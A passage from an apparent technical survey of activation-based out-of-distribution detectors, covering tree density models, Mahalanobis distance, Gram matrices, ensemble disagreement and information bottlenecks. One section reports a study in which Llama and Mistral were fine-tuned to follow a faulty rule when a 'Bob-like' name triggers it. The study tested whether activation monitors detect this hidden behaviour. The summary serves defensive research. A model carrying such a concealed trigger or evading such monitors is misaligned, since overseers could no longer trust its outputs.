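The tree counts each dependence once because it predicts each neuron from only one other neuron. Any neuron can be the root, and every other neuron's "parent" is the next neuron on the path to the root. The density is the probability of the root's activation times the probability of each other neuron's activation given its parent's. For the 512 identical neurons, each of the 511 links contributes 1 bit, which gives the correct total of 511 bits.

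In 1968, Chow and Liu introduced an efficient way to find the best tree for discrete variables. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the MI of every pair of neurons.
2. Sort the pairs from highest to lowest MI.
3. Go down the list and link each pair, unless the link would close a loop.
4. Stop when all the neurons are connected.

Suppose there are four neurons and the highest MIs are 0.5 bits for neurons 1 and 2, 0.4 for 2 and 3, 0.3 for 1 and 3, and 0.1 for 3 and 4. The procedure links 1 to 2 and 2 to 3. It skips 1 and 3 because they are already connected through 2, then links 3 to 4.

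Györfi and colleagues show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true density and a tree's density equals the total correlation minus the sum of the MIs along the tree. The tree with the highest total MI is therefore the best approximation, because it leaves out the least dependence. *Learning Nonparametric Forest Graphical Models with Prior Information* (2015) gives the average log density for a forest, which may consist of several unconnected trees. If the forest describes the data exactly, this average is the sum of the linked pairs' MIs minus the sum of the neurons' entropies. Bansal and colleagues measured the same two quantities, except that this formula includes MI only for linked pairs.

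Choosing the tree still requires an MI estimate for all 130,816 pairs, but only once and before deployment. The savings come afterwards:

| Estimator | All pairs of 512 neurons | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram, 10 × 10 bins | 13.1 million stored counts | 51,100 stored counts |
| Nearest neighbours, 1,000 images, no fast search | 131 million comparisons per input | 511,000 comparisons per input |
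| Trained critic | 130,816 networks | 511 networks |

Trees can also be estimated from limited data. A full histogram of 512 neurons with 10 bins each would have 10⁵¹² cells, while a tree needs only two-dimensional histograms. For bounded data with reasonably smooth densities, Györfi and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/4) in the number of samples n, however many variables there are. However, this error is the distance to the density of the best tree, which may itself be far from the true density. A tree misses three-way dependence like that of A, B and E, so it would miss much of the dependence in a layer where many neurons jointly determine one another.

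### The Gaussian case and the Mahalanobis distance

If the activations follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution, there is no need to choose pairs at all. Let μ be the vector of the neurons' mean activations and Σ their covariance matrix. The surprisal of the whole activation vector is

h(a) = ½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) + ½ log |Σ| + (N/2) log 2π.

The last two terms are the same for every input. The product (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) is the squared Mahalanobis distance, M², so the log density equals −M²/2 plus a constant. Ranking inputs by Mahalanobis distance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their surprisal under a Gaussian fit.

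Surprisal also equals the sum of the separate surprisals minus the pointwise total correlation, so the distance must contain both. To separate them, let zᵢ be the number of standard deviations between neuron i's activation and its mean. Each neuron's surprisal is zᵢ²/2 plus a constant. Subtracting h(a) from the sum of these surprisals gives

t(a) = ½ (Σ zᵢ² − M²) − ½ log |R|,

where R is the matrix of correlations between the neurons. Rearranging,

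M² = Σ zᵢ² − 2t(a) − log |R|.

A large Mahalanobis distance can thus come from individually extreme activations, which raise Σ zᵢ², or from a combination of activations that is unusual given the correlations between neurons, which lowers t(a). This standard baseline already combines the per-input versions of entropy and mutual information, with the weights that a Gaussian distribution implies.

For the two neurons with a correlation of 0.9, −log |R| is 1.66 and the figures are:

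| Activations | Σ zᵢ² | t(a), in nats | M² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 8 | 2.73 | 4.2 |
| (2, −2) | 8 | −35.17 | 80.0 |
| (5, 5) | 50 | 12.67 | 26.3 |

A threshold of 5.99 accepts 95% of ID inputs, so the detector accepts (2, 2) and rejects (5, 5) and (2, −2). The input (2, −2) is further out than (5, 5) by this measure, although its individual activations are much less extreme.

The same values of M² can be calculated using two perpendicular directions. ID inputs have a variance of 1.9 in the direction where both activations rise together and 0.1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. M² divides the squared distance along each direction by the variance in that direction, which gives 8/1.9 = 4.2, 8/0.1 = 80 and 50/1.9 = 26.3. A displacement in the second direction therefore adds 19 times as much to M² as an equal one in the first.

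A covariance matrix for 512 neurons contains one covariance for each of the 130,816 pairs, plus 512 variances. The Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of this matrix, which accounts for them jointly, so it doesn't double-count linear dependence the way a sum over pairs does. The ordinary inverse exists only if there are more training images than neurons, and estimates based on barely enough images will be noisy.

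### Distances to each class

A single Gaussian describes a classifier's features poorly if each class forms its own cluster. An input halfway between the dog and horse clusters may be close to the overall mean but unlike any training image. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) therefore calculates a separate mean μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.

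In the full method, Lee and colleagues first change the input slightly to bring it closer to its nearest class, which tends to reduce the distance more for ID inputs than for OOD ones. They also compute the distance at several layers and combine the results with weights from a logistic regression.

Because it subtracts class means, the class-conditional distance measures whether neurons vary together as they normally do within a class. Suppose two neurons are both high for dogs and both low for cats, but vary independently within each class. Their MI is high over the whole training set, but no dependence remains once the class mean is subtracted.

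*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different weakness, which is that many directions in the features are unrelated to the classes, and ordinary variation along them can mask the directions that matter for near-OOD inputs. Ren and colleagues fit an extra Gaussian to all the training data, ignoring the labels, and subtract the squared distance under that Gaussian from the squared distance to each class. The score is the smallest of these differences.

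For example, suppose dogs and cats form clusters centred on (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each with a variance of 1 in both directions. Together, the clusters have a variance of 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

| Input | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance under the overall fit | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), a typical dog | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| (3, 4) | 16 | 16.9 | −0.9 |
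| (0, 0), between the classes | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The input (3, 4) is the most unusual by ordinary distance but no more unusual than a typical dog by relative distance. The relative distance works better if the second direction contains only irrelevant variation, such as brightness, but worse if OOD inputs differ from ID inputs mainly in that direction. Multiplying the relative distance by −1/2 gives log(p(a|c)/p(a)) up to a constant, so it measures PMI between the activations and the class, not between neurons.

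### What a Gaussian fit misses

Covariance captures only linear relationships. Suppose two neurons have a correlation of 0.9 for half of the training images and −0.9 for the other half, so that a plot of their activations looks like an X. The overall correlation is zero, and M² is a² + b². This gives 8 for (2, 2), on an arm of the X, and 4 for (2, 0), between two arms. The fit therefore treats (2, 0) as more typical, although the true density is about 2,300 times higher at (2, 2). Czyż and colleagues tested MI estimators on a distribution of this kind. The nearest-neighbour estimator did best, and the one that assumes normal distributions detected no information.

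A tree with histograms could detect the X, while a Gaussian fit uses the linear relationships between all pairs at once, so neither approach is strictly better. Both miss the three-way dependence between A, B and E.

Gaussian fits are also sensitive to bad data. In another experiment, Czyż and colleagues replaced some of one variable's values with widely scattered noise, and replacing only 5% of them could make the Gaussian-based MI estimate unreliable. A few corrupted images in the training set could similarly inflate the covariance matrix and make unusual inputs look normal.

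### Gram matrices

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2020) checks pairs of features without estimating probabilities. Because each channel of a convolutional network produces a map of activations, even a single image shows whether two channels are active in the same places. For channels i and j, the entry of the Gram matrix is

Gᵢⱼ = Σ Fᵢ(s) Fⱼ(s),

where Fᵢ(s) is the activation of channel i at position s and the sum covers all positions. Suppose one channel responds to ears with activations of 4, 0, 0 and 0 at four positions, and another responds to fur with 3, 1, 1 and 0. The entry for the pair is 12. If the fur activations were 0, 1, 1 and 3 instead, neither channel's average would change, but the entry would be zero because the ear would no longer be where the fur is strongest.

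The detector then works in four steps:

1. For each class, record the lowest and highest value of every entry over the training images.
2. For a new image, compare each entry with the range for the predicted class. An entry inside the range has a deviation of zero. For an entry outside it, the deviation is the distance to the nearest limit, divided by the size of that limit.
3. Add up the deviations in each layer and divide the total by the layer's average total on held-out ID images.
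4. Add up the results over the layers, and treat a high total as a sign that the image is OOD.

If the entry for fur and ear ranges from 8 to 20 for dogs, an entry of 12 adds nothing and an entry of 0 adds (8 − 0)/8 = 1. Sastry and Oore also compute higher-order versions, which raise the activations to a power p before multiplying them and take the p-th root of the sum. Higher powers give more weight to the strongest activations.

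This resembles a test of PMI but, unlike PMI, does not correct for how common each activation is by itself. Doubling all the activations in an image quadruples every entry of its Gram matrix, so a high deviation can mean that the channels respond too strongly rather than in the wrong combination. The limits also depend only on extreme values, so a single odd training image can widen a range, and a rare value inside the range counts as normal. Because the method sums deviations over all pairs of channels, it can count one anomaly many times.

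### Mechanistic anomaly detection in language models

Mechanistic anomaly detection uses a model's internal activity to detect when it is producing answers in an unusual way. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tested several of these distances for this purpose in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to follow different rules depending on a name in the prompt. The model should answer correctly when the name is "Alice-like", but use a faulty rule of thumb that sometimes gives the right answer anyway when the name is "Bob-like".

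The detectors learned what was normal from trusted prompts, which had one of four Alice-like names and came from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test prompts came from the hardest quarter and had one of 12 other Alice-like names or one of 12 Bob-like names. The detectors had to flag the Bob-like prompts and accept the Alice-like ones. This test is demanding because the Alice-like test prompts also differed from the trusted prompts in name and difficulty, so a score that detected any difference would flag both groups.

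Johnston and colleagues calculated the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the trusted activations in each layer. They also used a score called quantum entropy, which is a kind of weighted distance, not the entropy of any neuron. To compute it, they rescaled the activations so that the trusted data varied equally in every direction, then looked for directions in which the test data varied more. The score is a compromise between the Mahalanobis distance and the distance along the direction with the most excess variation.

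A simple calculation shows why this can help. In 512 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of normal inputs averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. An anomaly that shifts inputs by five standard deviations in one direction adds only 25 to the average, so the AUROC would be about 70%. Measuring distance only along that direction would raise it above 99.9%. Quantum entropy estimates the direction from a batch of unlabelled test inputs that includes the anomalies, so it isn't a purely single-input score and wouldn't help detect the first anomalous input to arrive.

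Combining all layers, the average AUROC was:

| Score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 81.6% | 74.1% |
| Quantum entropy | 93.6% | 79.1% |

An earlier write-up by EleutherAI gave 87.1% for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral. The averages conceal large differences between tasks:

| Task | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, quantum entropy | Mistral, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
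| Addition | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subtraction | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Modular addition | 96.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Squaring | 100% | 100% | – |
| Hemisphere of a city | 51.7% | 62.2% | 100% |
| Population of a city | 49.1% | 53.8% | 100% |
| Sentiment | 54.1% | 78.9% | 97.5% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 53.2% | 57.1% | 81.4% |
| Science questions | 36.5% | 38.6% | 63.7% |

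The detectors had no unusual behaviour to find in Llama on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, because Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on the test questions. Leaving out those three tasks raises Llama's averages to 85.7% for the Mahalanobis distance and 90.4% for quantum entropy, but most of the remaining tasks are arithmetic. Llama had learned the faulty rules for population and sentiment, yet the Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance on both.

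Detection was also difficult on the science questions because the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so normal test prompts probably looked unusual too. An AUROC of 36.5% means that Bob-like prompts tended to look more normal than Alice-like ones. The population task had a similar shift in answers, but quantum entropy still reached 100% on Mistral, so such a shift doesn't always prevent detection. In a middle layer of Mistral on that task, EleutherAI found that the direction with the most variation separated Alice-like from Bob-like prompts, and the direction with the second most separated easy questions from hard ones. Detection may depend on whether the shift from Alice to Bob and the shift from easy to hard lie in different directions.

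High scores can also be misleading. On modular addition, Mistral had not properly learned the faulty rule, yet quantum entropy separated the two groups perfectly. It may have been detecting the names, or something associated with them. The original version of the test used only "Alice" and "Bob", so detectors could succeed by recognising a name. Johnston and colleagues added the extra names for this reason, and the change made detection harder on most tasks.

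More elaborate estimates of rarity did not improve detection. For Llama, Johnston and colleagues trained a normalizing flow, a network that converts activations into a simple distribution whose density is easy to calculate. They used that density as the score, which is the closest thing in the study to the surprisal of a whole activation vector, and got an average AUROC of only 58.1%. The flow was trained on activations from the model before fine-tuning, which may have hurt it. Another score used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Counting the active features that had never appeared on trusted prompts gave 73.7%, almost the same as the Mahalanobis distance. The AUROCs of these two scores had a correlation of 0.99, so they tended to do well or badly on the same tasks and layers.

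The study doesn't show how much the dependence between neurons contributed. A direct test would compare the full Mahalanobis distance with a version that ignores all covariances, using the same activations. Johnston and colleagues used the simplified version only on the autoencoder's features, where it reached 72.9%. They also tried a simplified relative Mahalanobis distance in preliminary experiments but dropped it because it performed poorly compared with the ordinary one.

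## Mutual information with the label, the weights or the input

Some OOD scores called "entropy" or "mutual information" measure how uncertain a network's output is, how much a prediction depends on the network's weights, or how much information the activations carry about the label or the input. They don't measure how rare a neuron's activation is or how well two activations fit together.

### Output entropy and disagreement between networks

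A classifier's output entropy for one input x, written H(y|x), is the entropy of its class probabilities. Unlike activation entropy, it can be computed for a single input, because the softmax function supplies those probabilities. A high value suggests an OOD input. The street sign that a classifier labels "dog" with 95% probability has an output entropy of 0.33 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58 bits for three classes, so a detector using this score would treat it as in-distribution.

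Mutual information between the prediction and the weights requires more than one plausible set of weights. The usual source is a deep ensemble, which consists of M networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. If p_m is the output of network m, then

I(y;w|x) ≈ H[(1/M) Σ p_m] − (1/M) Σ H[p_m].

The first term, the ensemble entropy, is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The second is the average entropy of the networks' separate predictions. The difference measures how much the networks disagree. No pointwise version is necessary, because the input stays fixed and the average runs over networks.

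Suppose two networks classify images as dogs or cats:

| Probability of "dog" | Ensemble entropy (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | MI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The ensemble entropy is the same in the last three rows, but the MI is high only when the networks are confident in different answers. Two networks that are equally unsure have an MI of zero.

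MI should help detect OOD inputs because training constrains the networks in an ensemble only near the training data, so they should behave more differently from each other further away. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that demonstrations of this idea tend to use simple, low-dimensional data. They tested it on five ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with nine OOD datasets. The table gives the average FPR95 over all nine datasets and the individual FPR95 for two of them. Near-ImageNet-200 contains other ImageNet classes that resemble the training classes.

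| Score | All nine | Near-ImageNet-200 | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy of a single network | 62.1% | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Ensemble entropy | 58.0% | 80.9% | 57.2% |
| Average entropy | 57.5% | 80.4% | 52.3% |
| MI | 78.8% | 84.2% | 90.1% |

MI was worse than the output entropy of one network, even though it required five. On iNaturalist, it accepted nine in ten OOD images.

Xia and Bouganis attribute the failure to the second term of the formula, the average entropy. Each network's prediction tended to have high entropy on OOD images, which limits how much the predictions can differ from each other. With K classes, the ensemble entropy can't exceed log₂ K, so the MI can't exceed log₂ K minus the average entropy. The high average entropy that distinguished OOD images therefore also limited their MI, which largely explains why MI did badly. Among images with the same average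 entropy, ID and OOD images had similar MI, except that MI was slightly higher for a dataset of textures.

The exception was ImageNet-O, a collection of OOD images selected because a ResNet makes confident predictions on them, where MI was the best score. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the networks were individually more confident on these images and so could disagree more, as in the last row of the two-network example. MI may therefore be useful for OOD inputs that output entropy misses, although one adversarially selected dataset is weak evidence for that.

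Ensembles detect OOD inputs better than single networks do, even if disagreement between the networks isn't a good signal. Xia and Bouganis argue that this is because each network's entropy is a detector with its own mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. If so, averaging should also help with other scores. When they averaged energy, a score computed from the logits, over the five networks, the mean FPR95 fell from 47.7% to 43.4%, the best result in their comparison.

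### How general the failure is

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues later found similar results on smaller images. Their paper, *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024), compared a family of related measures using ensembles of ten networks. They divide ensemble entropy, which they call total uncertainty, into aleatoric uncertainty (average entropy) and epistemic uncertainty (MI). Aleatoric uncertainty is meant to reflect ambiguity in the data, such as a blurred photograph that could show a dog or a cat. Epistemic uncertainty is meant to reflect not knowing the right weights, so it is the part researchers usually expect to rise on OOD inputs.

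Schweighofer and colleagues tested 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, Tiny ImageNet and a set of scenes. Total and aleatoric measures generally had higher AUROCs than epistemic ones. An epistemic measure had the highest AUROC for only one pair, Tiny ImageNet against house numbers. One explanation they offer is that these datasets contain little noise. If few ID images are ambiguous, an undecided output is unusual.

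The results were different for covariate shift. Schweighofer and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images at five levels of severity. Epistemic measures were best at detecting intermediate levels of corruption, and all three kinds of measure did equally well at the highest level. So the evidence against MI is strongest for new classes and doesn't extend to every change in image quality.

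*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports a more favourable result for MI. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, MI detected OOD images better than two other epistemic measures, which replace its logarithmic penalty for wrong predictions with other penalties. One of them is zero whenever the networks agree on the most likely class, even if their confidence differs. Because the comparison ranks only epistemic measures, all three could still be worse than plain output entropy. The paper also cautions that MI's lead may depend on the shift and the test.

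*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects in principle to using epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection, because it concerns which class label is right, not whether the input is OOD. As an animal classifier receives more ID data, the range of plausible weights narrows and epistemic uncertainty shrinks, but a street sign is as OOD as before. The argument is most convincing when ID data eventually determine the weights. In a large network they may not, since two sets of weights can give the same answers for every animal and different answers for a street sign. Even then, the score depends on whether the networks in the ensemble happen to differ on street signs.

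### What the activations reveal about the label

The correct label of a new input is unknown, so a detector has to use the predicted label y to compute the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the activations a and the label, log₂ [p(y|a) / p(y)]. If p(y|a) comes from the network's own output, the PMI adds little. With K equally common classes, p(y) is always 1/K, so the PMI is log₂ K plus the log₂ of the top class's probability. It therefore ranks inputs in the same order as that probability, which is the standard baseline. Averaging the PMI over the possible labels, weighted by their predicted probabilities, gives log₂ K − H(y|x), which produces the same ranking as output entropy.

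When some classes are more common than others, PMI gives a different ranking, though not obviously a better one. Suppose 80% of the training images show dogs and 5% show horses. A prediction of "dog" with 95% probability has a PMI of log₂(0.95/0.8), or 0.25 bits. A prediction of "horse" with 60% probability has a PMI of log₂(0.6/0.05), or 3.58 bits. If high PMI indicates an ID input, the image classified as a horse looks much more in-distribution than the one classified as a dog, even though its prediction is less confident.

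Pointwise V-information (PVI) replaces the true probabilities with those that a chosen family of models, V, can learn. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) introduced it to measure how hard individual examples are for a model. It requires two models from the family, g′ trained with the inputs and g trained with empty inputs, so that g can learn only how common each label is. Then

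PVI(x→y) = log₂ g′\[x\](y) − log₂ g\[∅\](y).

If g gives each of three animal labels a probability of 1/3 and g′ gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, the PVI is 1.43 bits. If g′ gives "dog" only 0.1, the PVI is −1.74 bits. When PVI is applied to activations, x is the activation vector and g′ can be a small classifier trained on such vectors.

Unlike PMI, PVI counts only the information that the chosen models can use. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way doesn't change the mutual information between image and label, because the rearrangement can be reversed. But it could make the label much harder for a convolutional network to predict, which would lower the PVI.

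Pointwise sliced mutual information (PSI) avoids estimating densities in many dimensions. *Sliced Mutual Information* (Goldfeld and Greenewald, 2021) reduces each variable to a single number by projecting it onto a random direction, computes the MI of these numbers, and averages over many directions. For activations, each projection is a randomly weighted sum of the neurons. PSI averages the PMI between such sums and the label, so it needs only one-dimensional densities for each class.

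In *Pointwise Information Measures as Confidence Estimators in Deep Neural Networks*, Wongso, Ghosh and Motani (2025) compared PMI, PVI and PSI as post-hoc measures of confidence on standard image models and datasets. PVI predicted classifier errors consistently better than PMI, PSI and existing post-hoc baselines. On calibration, which is whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, PVI matched temperature scaling, a simple method that divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. They also report that substituting PVI for softmax outputs can improve other confidence methods.

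Neither of these tasks is OOD detection, and the study's abstract reports no test on OOD inputs. Failure prediction separates right answers from wrong ones, typically on images from the familiar classes. A score can do this well by recognising ID images that lie between two classes, but an OOD image, such as a street sign, may not lie between classes. If the sign's activations resemble those of typical dogs, the classifier used to compute PVI can be just as confident in "dog" as the original network, and the PVI will be high.

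### Sliced mutual information in many dimensions

PSI also inherits a weakness of sliced MI. Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Slicing*, analysed two normally distributed vectors, each with d independent components, with correlation ρ between matching components. Their MI is −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²), so it grows as components are added. Sliced MI falls towards zero, because projections of the two vectors onto separately chosen random directions are usually almost uncorrelated. Even as ρ approaches 1, sliced MI can't exceed 3/(d − 1) nats, or about 0.006 nats for 512 components.

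Repetition has the opposite effect. With 512 components and a correlation of 0.9, the MI is about 425 nats and the sliced MI about 0.0008 nats. Replacing every component of each vector with a copy of its first component destroys nearly all the information, and the MI falls to 0.83 nats. But sliced MI rises to 0.83 nats, because every projection is now a multiple of the first component. Semenenko and colleagues conclude that sliced MI favours redundant information over informative content.

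The calculation involves two high-dimensional vectors, whereas PSI pairs activations with one class label, so the figures don't carry over directly. PSI can still be diluted in a similar way. Suppose dogs and cats differ along only one of 512 directions, where their means are ten standard deviations apart, and within each class images vary equally in every direction. Along a random direction, the means will typically be less than half a standard deviation apart. The dilution would be weaker in a layer where many neurons repeat the same class information.

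### What the activations reveal about the input

In an ordinary network without added noise, the input x determines the activations exactly, so the mutual information between them is either infinite or trivial. Suppose a neuron's activation varies evenly between 0 and 1. Recording it in 10 bins gives 3.3 bits about the input, 100 bins give 6.6 bits, and each further doubling of the number of bins adds one bit. An exact activation can be divided into ever narrower bins, so the total has no limit. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, explain that a finite value requires bins or noise that the network itself does not use, which makes them somewhat arbitrary.

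Treating the inputs as a finite list makes the MI finite but no more useful. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that for networks with strictly increasing activation functions, such as tanh, the MI is provably infinite for continuous inputs and constant for discrete ones. For example, if 1,000 equally likely images all produce different activations, the MI is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, whatever the network has learned.

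Binning can also produce apparent effects. Earlier research found that networks first gain information about their inputs during training and then lose some of it, and linked this loss to good performance on new data. Saxe and colleagues reproduced the loss in networks with tanh neurons, whose activations lie between −1 and 1. As the weights grow, most activations move close to −1 or 1 and fall into two bins, so the estimate falls to about 1 bit. ReLU networks trained in the same way showed no such loss, and networks can perform well on new data without it. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen confirmed that different ways of binning can lead to opposite conclusions. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) illustrates that with wide enough bins, nearly all inputs share one bin and the estimate is close to zero.

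Let t be the binned activations for a single input x. The pointwise MI between x and t is log [p(t|x)/p(t)]. Since the input determines t, p(t|x) is 1, and the pointwise MI reduces to −log p(t), the surprisal of the binned activations. Computing "mutual information with the input" for a new image therefore gives the same rarity score, which depends on bin width.

### The rate of a variational information bottleneck

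Adding noise to the network itself gives the mutual information a definite value. The information bottleneck is a training objective that rewards a representation Z for information about the label Y and penalises information about the input X:

maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X),

where β sets the size of the penalty. In a deterministic network, Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, showed that this objective is either infinite for almost all weights or changes only in steps, so ordinary gradient-based training can't use it. The variational information bottleneck (VIB) avoids the problem by making the representation random. For each input, the network outputs a distribution e(z|x) over short lists of numbers called codes, and predicts the label from a code drawn at random. It also learns a distribution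 m(z) that describes the codes of the training data as a whole.

The rate of an input is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

R(x) = KL[e(z|x) ‖ m(z)].

The average rate over ID inputs equals I(Z;X) plus a term for any error in m, so it is an upper bound on the mutual information. When m is exact, the rate for a single input is what DeWeese and Meister call surprise.

Suppose a code is a single number and m is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An input whose code has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 has a rate of 0.32 nats. Moving the mean to 3 raises the rate to 4.82 nats, because few training inputs have codes there. But a code with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 also has a higher rate, 1.81 nats, because it is more precise, so a high rate doesn't always mean that the code is unusual.

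Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, tested the rate on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, using codes of three numbers. They compared it with output entropy in the same network and in an ordinary one. The ordinary network also had a version with temperature scaling, which divided the logits by 100. The OOD images were random noise, handwritten digits, and mirrored or upside-down clothes. Flipping is a covariate shift, since the kind of garment doesn't change. The figures are AUROCs:

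| OOD images | Ordinary network, entropy | Ordinary network, entropy after scaling | VIB, entropy | VIB, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 73.2% | 88.9% | 83.2% | 92.7% |
| Flipped left to right | 66.0% | 67.8% | 65.7% | 68.7% |
| Flipped upside down | 85.6% | 92.1% | 86.4% | 89.7% |

The rate was better than the same network's output entropy on all four. Compared with the ordinary network with scaled logits, it was better on two and worse on two, and scaling requires no retraining. Mirrored clothes were hard to detect with every score. Many garments look much the same when mirrored, but nearly all the shoes in the dataset point left, and the rate rose markedly only for the shoe classes.

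The order reversed for detecting wrong answers on ordinary test images, where the VIB network's entropy had an AUROC of 91.2% and its rate only 84.7%. Scaling the ordinary network's logits, which had helped detect OOD images, lowered its AUROC from 91.3% to 74.7%. PVI's success at predicting failures therefore should not be treated as evidence about OOD inputs.

The images with extreme rates help explain the difference, because many were unusual but still ID. One handbag had a high rate, apparently because of its unusually long handle, although the network classified it as a handbag with certainty. In a version with two-number codes, Alemi and colleagues looked at the ten highest-rate images from a mixture of normal and upside-down clothes, and only five were upside down. The other five included two pictures that each showed two pairs of trousers, and the network classified both correctly.

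The rate is the clearest success among the quantities in this section, though the evidence comes from a short case study on one small dataset. The network also has to be trained with the bottleneck from the start, so the method isn't post-hoc.

### Is a trained critic undefined on OOD inputs?

Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Total Variation Estimation*, object to Xia and Bouganis's use of MI for OOD detection. They say the method calculates MI for ID images and extends it to OOD images, which they call invalid because the function is "not defined for OOD data".

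The objection doesn't apply to Xia and Bouganis's method. They calculate MI from the softmax outputs of five networks, which can be computed for any image, and the formula doesn't require the image's probability under the training distribution. MI performed poorly in their experiments because of how the networks responded to OOD images.

It has more force against a critic trained to estimate PMI. A critic will also return a number for any input, but the ratio inside the PMI, p(a,b)/(p(a)p(b)), may not exist. There are two cases:

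- If two familiar values never occur together, the joint density is zero while the separate densities are not. The ratio is zero, and its log is minus infinity. Shuffled training pairs include such combinations, so the critic can learn to give them a low output.
- If one of the values never occurs at all, the ratio is 0/0. No training pair contains that value, so the critic's output depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

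*Combating the Instability of Mutual Information-based Losses via Regularization* (Choi and Lee, 2020) reports the first case in a small experiment with a known answer. The critic separated genuine pairs from impossible ones, and its outputs for the impossible pairs could fall without limit as training continued. With the Donsker–Varadhan objective, which leaves a constant undetermined, all its outputs also drifted together after the MI estimate settled, so an operator would have to set the threshold after training.

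So the objection holds for unfamiliar values but not for unfamiliar combinations of familiar ones. Even for unfamiliar values, a score may still work without a theoretical target. An ordinary classifier has no correct class for a street sign either, but its output entropy detects many OOD images.

Ma and colleagues' own method, TV-OOD, gives the critic OOD examples to learn from. These are either images from other datasets or ID images cut into small blocks and rearranged until they are unrecognisable. All of them get an extra, fake label. A critic T(x,y) then learns to distinguish genuine pairs of image and label from shuffled pairs. It maximises an estimate of total variation, another measure of the difference between two distributions:

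TV = max { E_genuine[T] − E_shuffled[T] }, with T between −½ and ½.

The score of an image is T for the predicted label, minus a weighted average of T over all the labels. Suppose there are three equally common animals and the fake label has half the weight. An ideal image of a dog has a T of ½ for "dog" and −½ for every other label, so the weighted average is −⅓ and the score is ½ + ⅓, or 0.83. If the classifier calls an OOD image "dog", but T is ½ for the fake label and −½ for every other label, the weighted average is 0 and the score is −½.

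To see whether total variation mattered, Ma and colleagues changed the objective and measured FPR95:

| Objective | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ImageNet, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 41.58% | 30.01% |
| KL divergence (Donsker–Varadhan form) | 52.92% | 41.78% |
| Reverse KL divergence | 51.75% | 37.12% |
| Pearson's χ² | 92.31% | 82.11% |
| Plain ID-or-OOD classifier | 57.59% | 45.62% |

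Only the KL version estimates mutual information, and it was about 11 percentage points worse than total variation in both settings. Ma and colleagues point out that the KL objective contains the log of an average over the whole dataset, so estimating it from small batches introduces bias, while total variation has no such term. The limits on T may also help by stopping a few extreme outputs from dominating training, but the comparison doesn't isolate either cause.

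These figures are for critics trained without images from other datasets. Adding such images lowered TV-OOD's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 41.58% to 27.39%, a larger improvement than replacing the KL objective with total variation gave. The method's advantage also depended on the network. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and no outside images, TV-OOD had an FPR95 of 46.01%, compared with 34.16% for the Mahalanobis distance, which needs no OOD examples at all.

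## The standard detectors and how activation scores compare with them

An activation score is worth using only if it outperforms the standard detectors on the same network or improves their results when combined with them. Most of these detectors are simple and use the network's outputs, the distance from a new activation vector to those of the training images, or both. Some alter the activations before computing the outputs. Several already include a form of surprisal or a measure of how well neurons' activations fit together.

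### Scores from the outputs

The oldest baseline, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the maximum softmax probability, the probability that the network gives its predicted class:

S(x) = max exp(l_c) / Σ exp(l_j),

where l_c is the logit of class c. The street sign with logits of 6, 3 and 1 scores 95%, so this baseline accepts it.

ODIN changes this in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax, and it shifts the input slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence:

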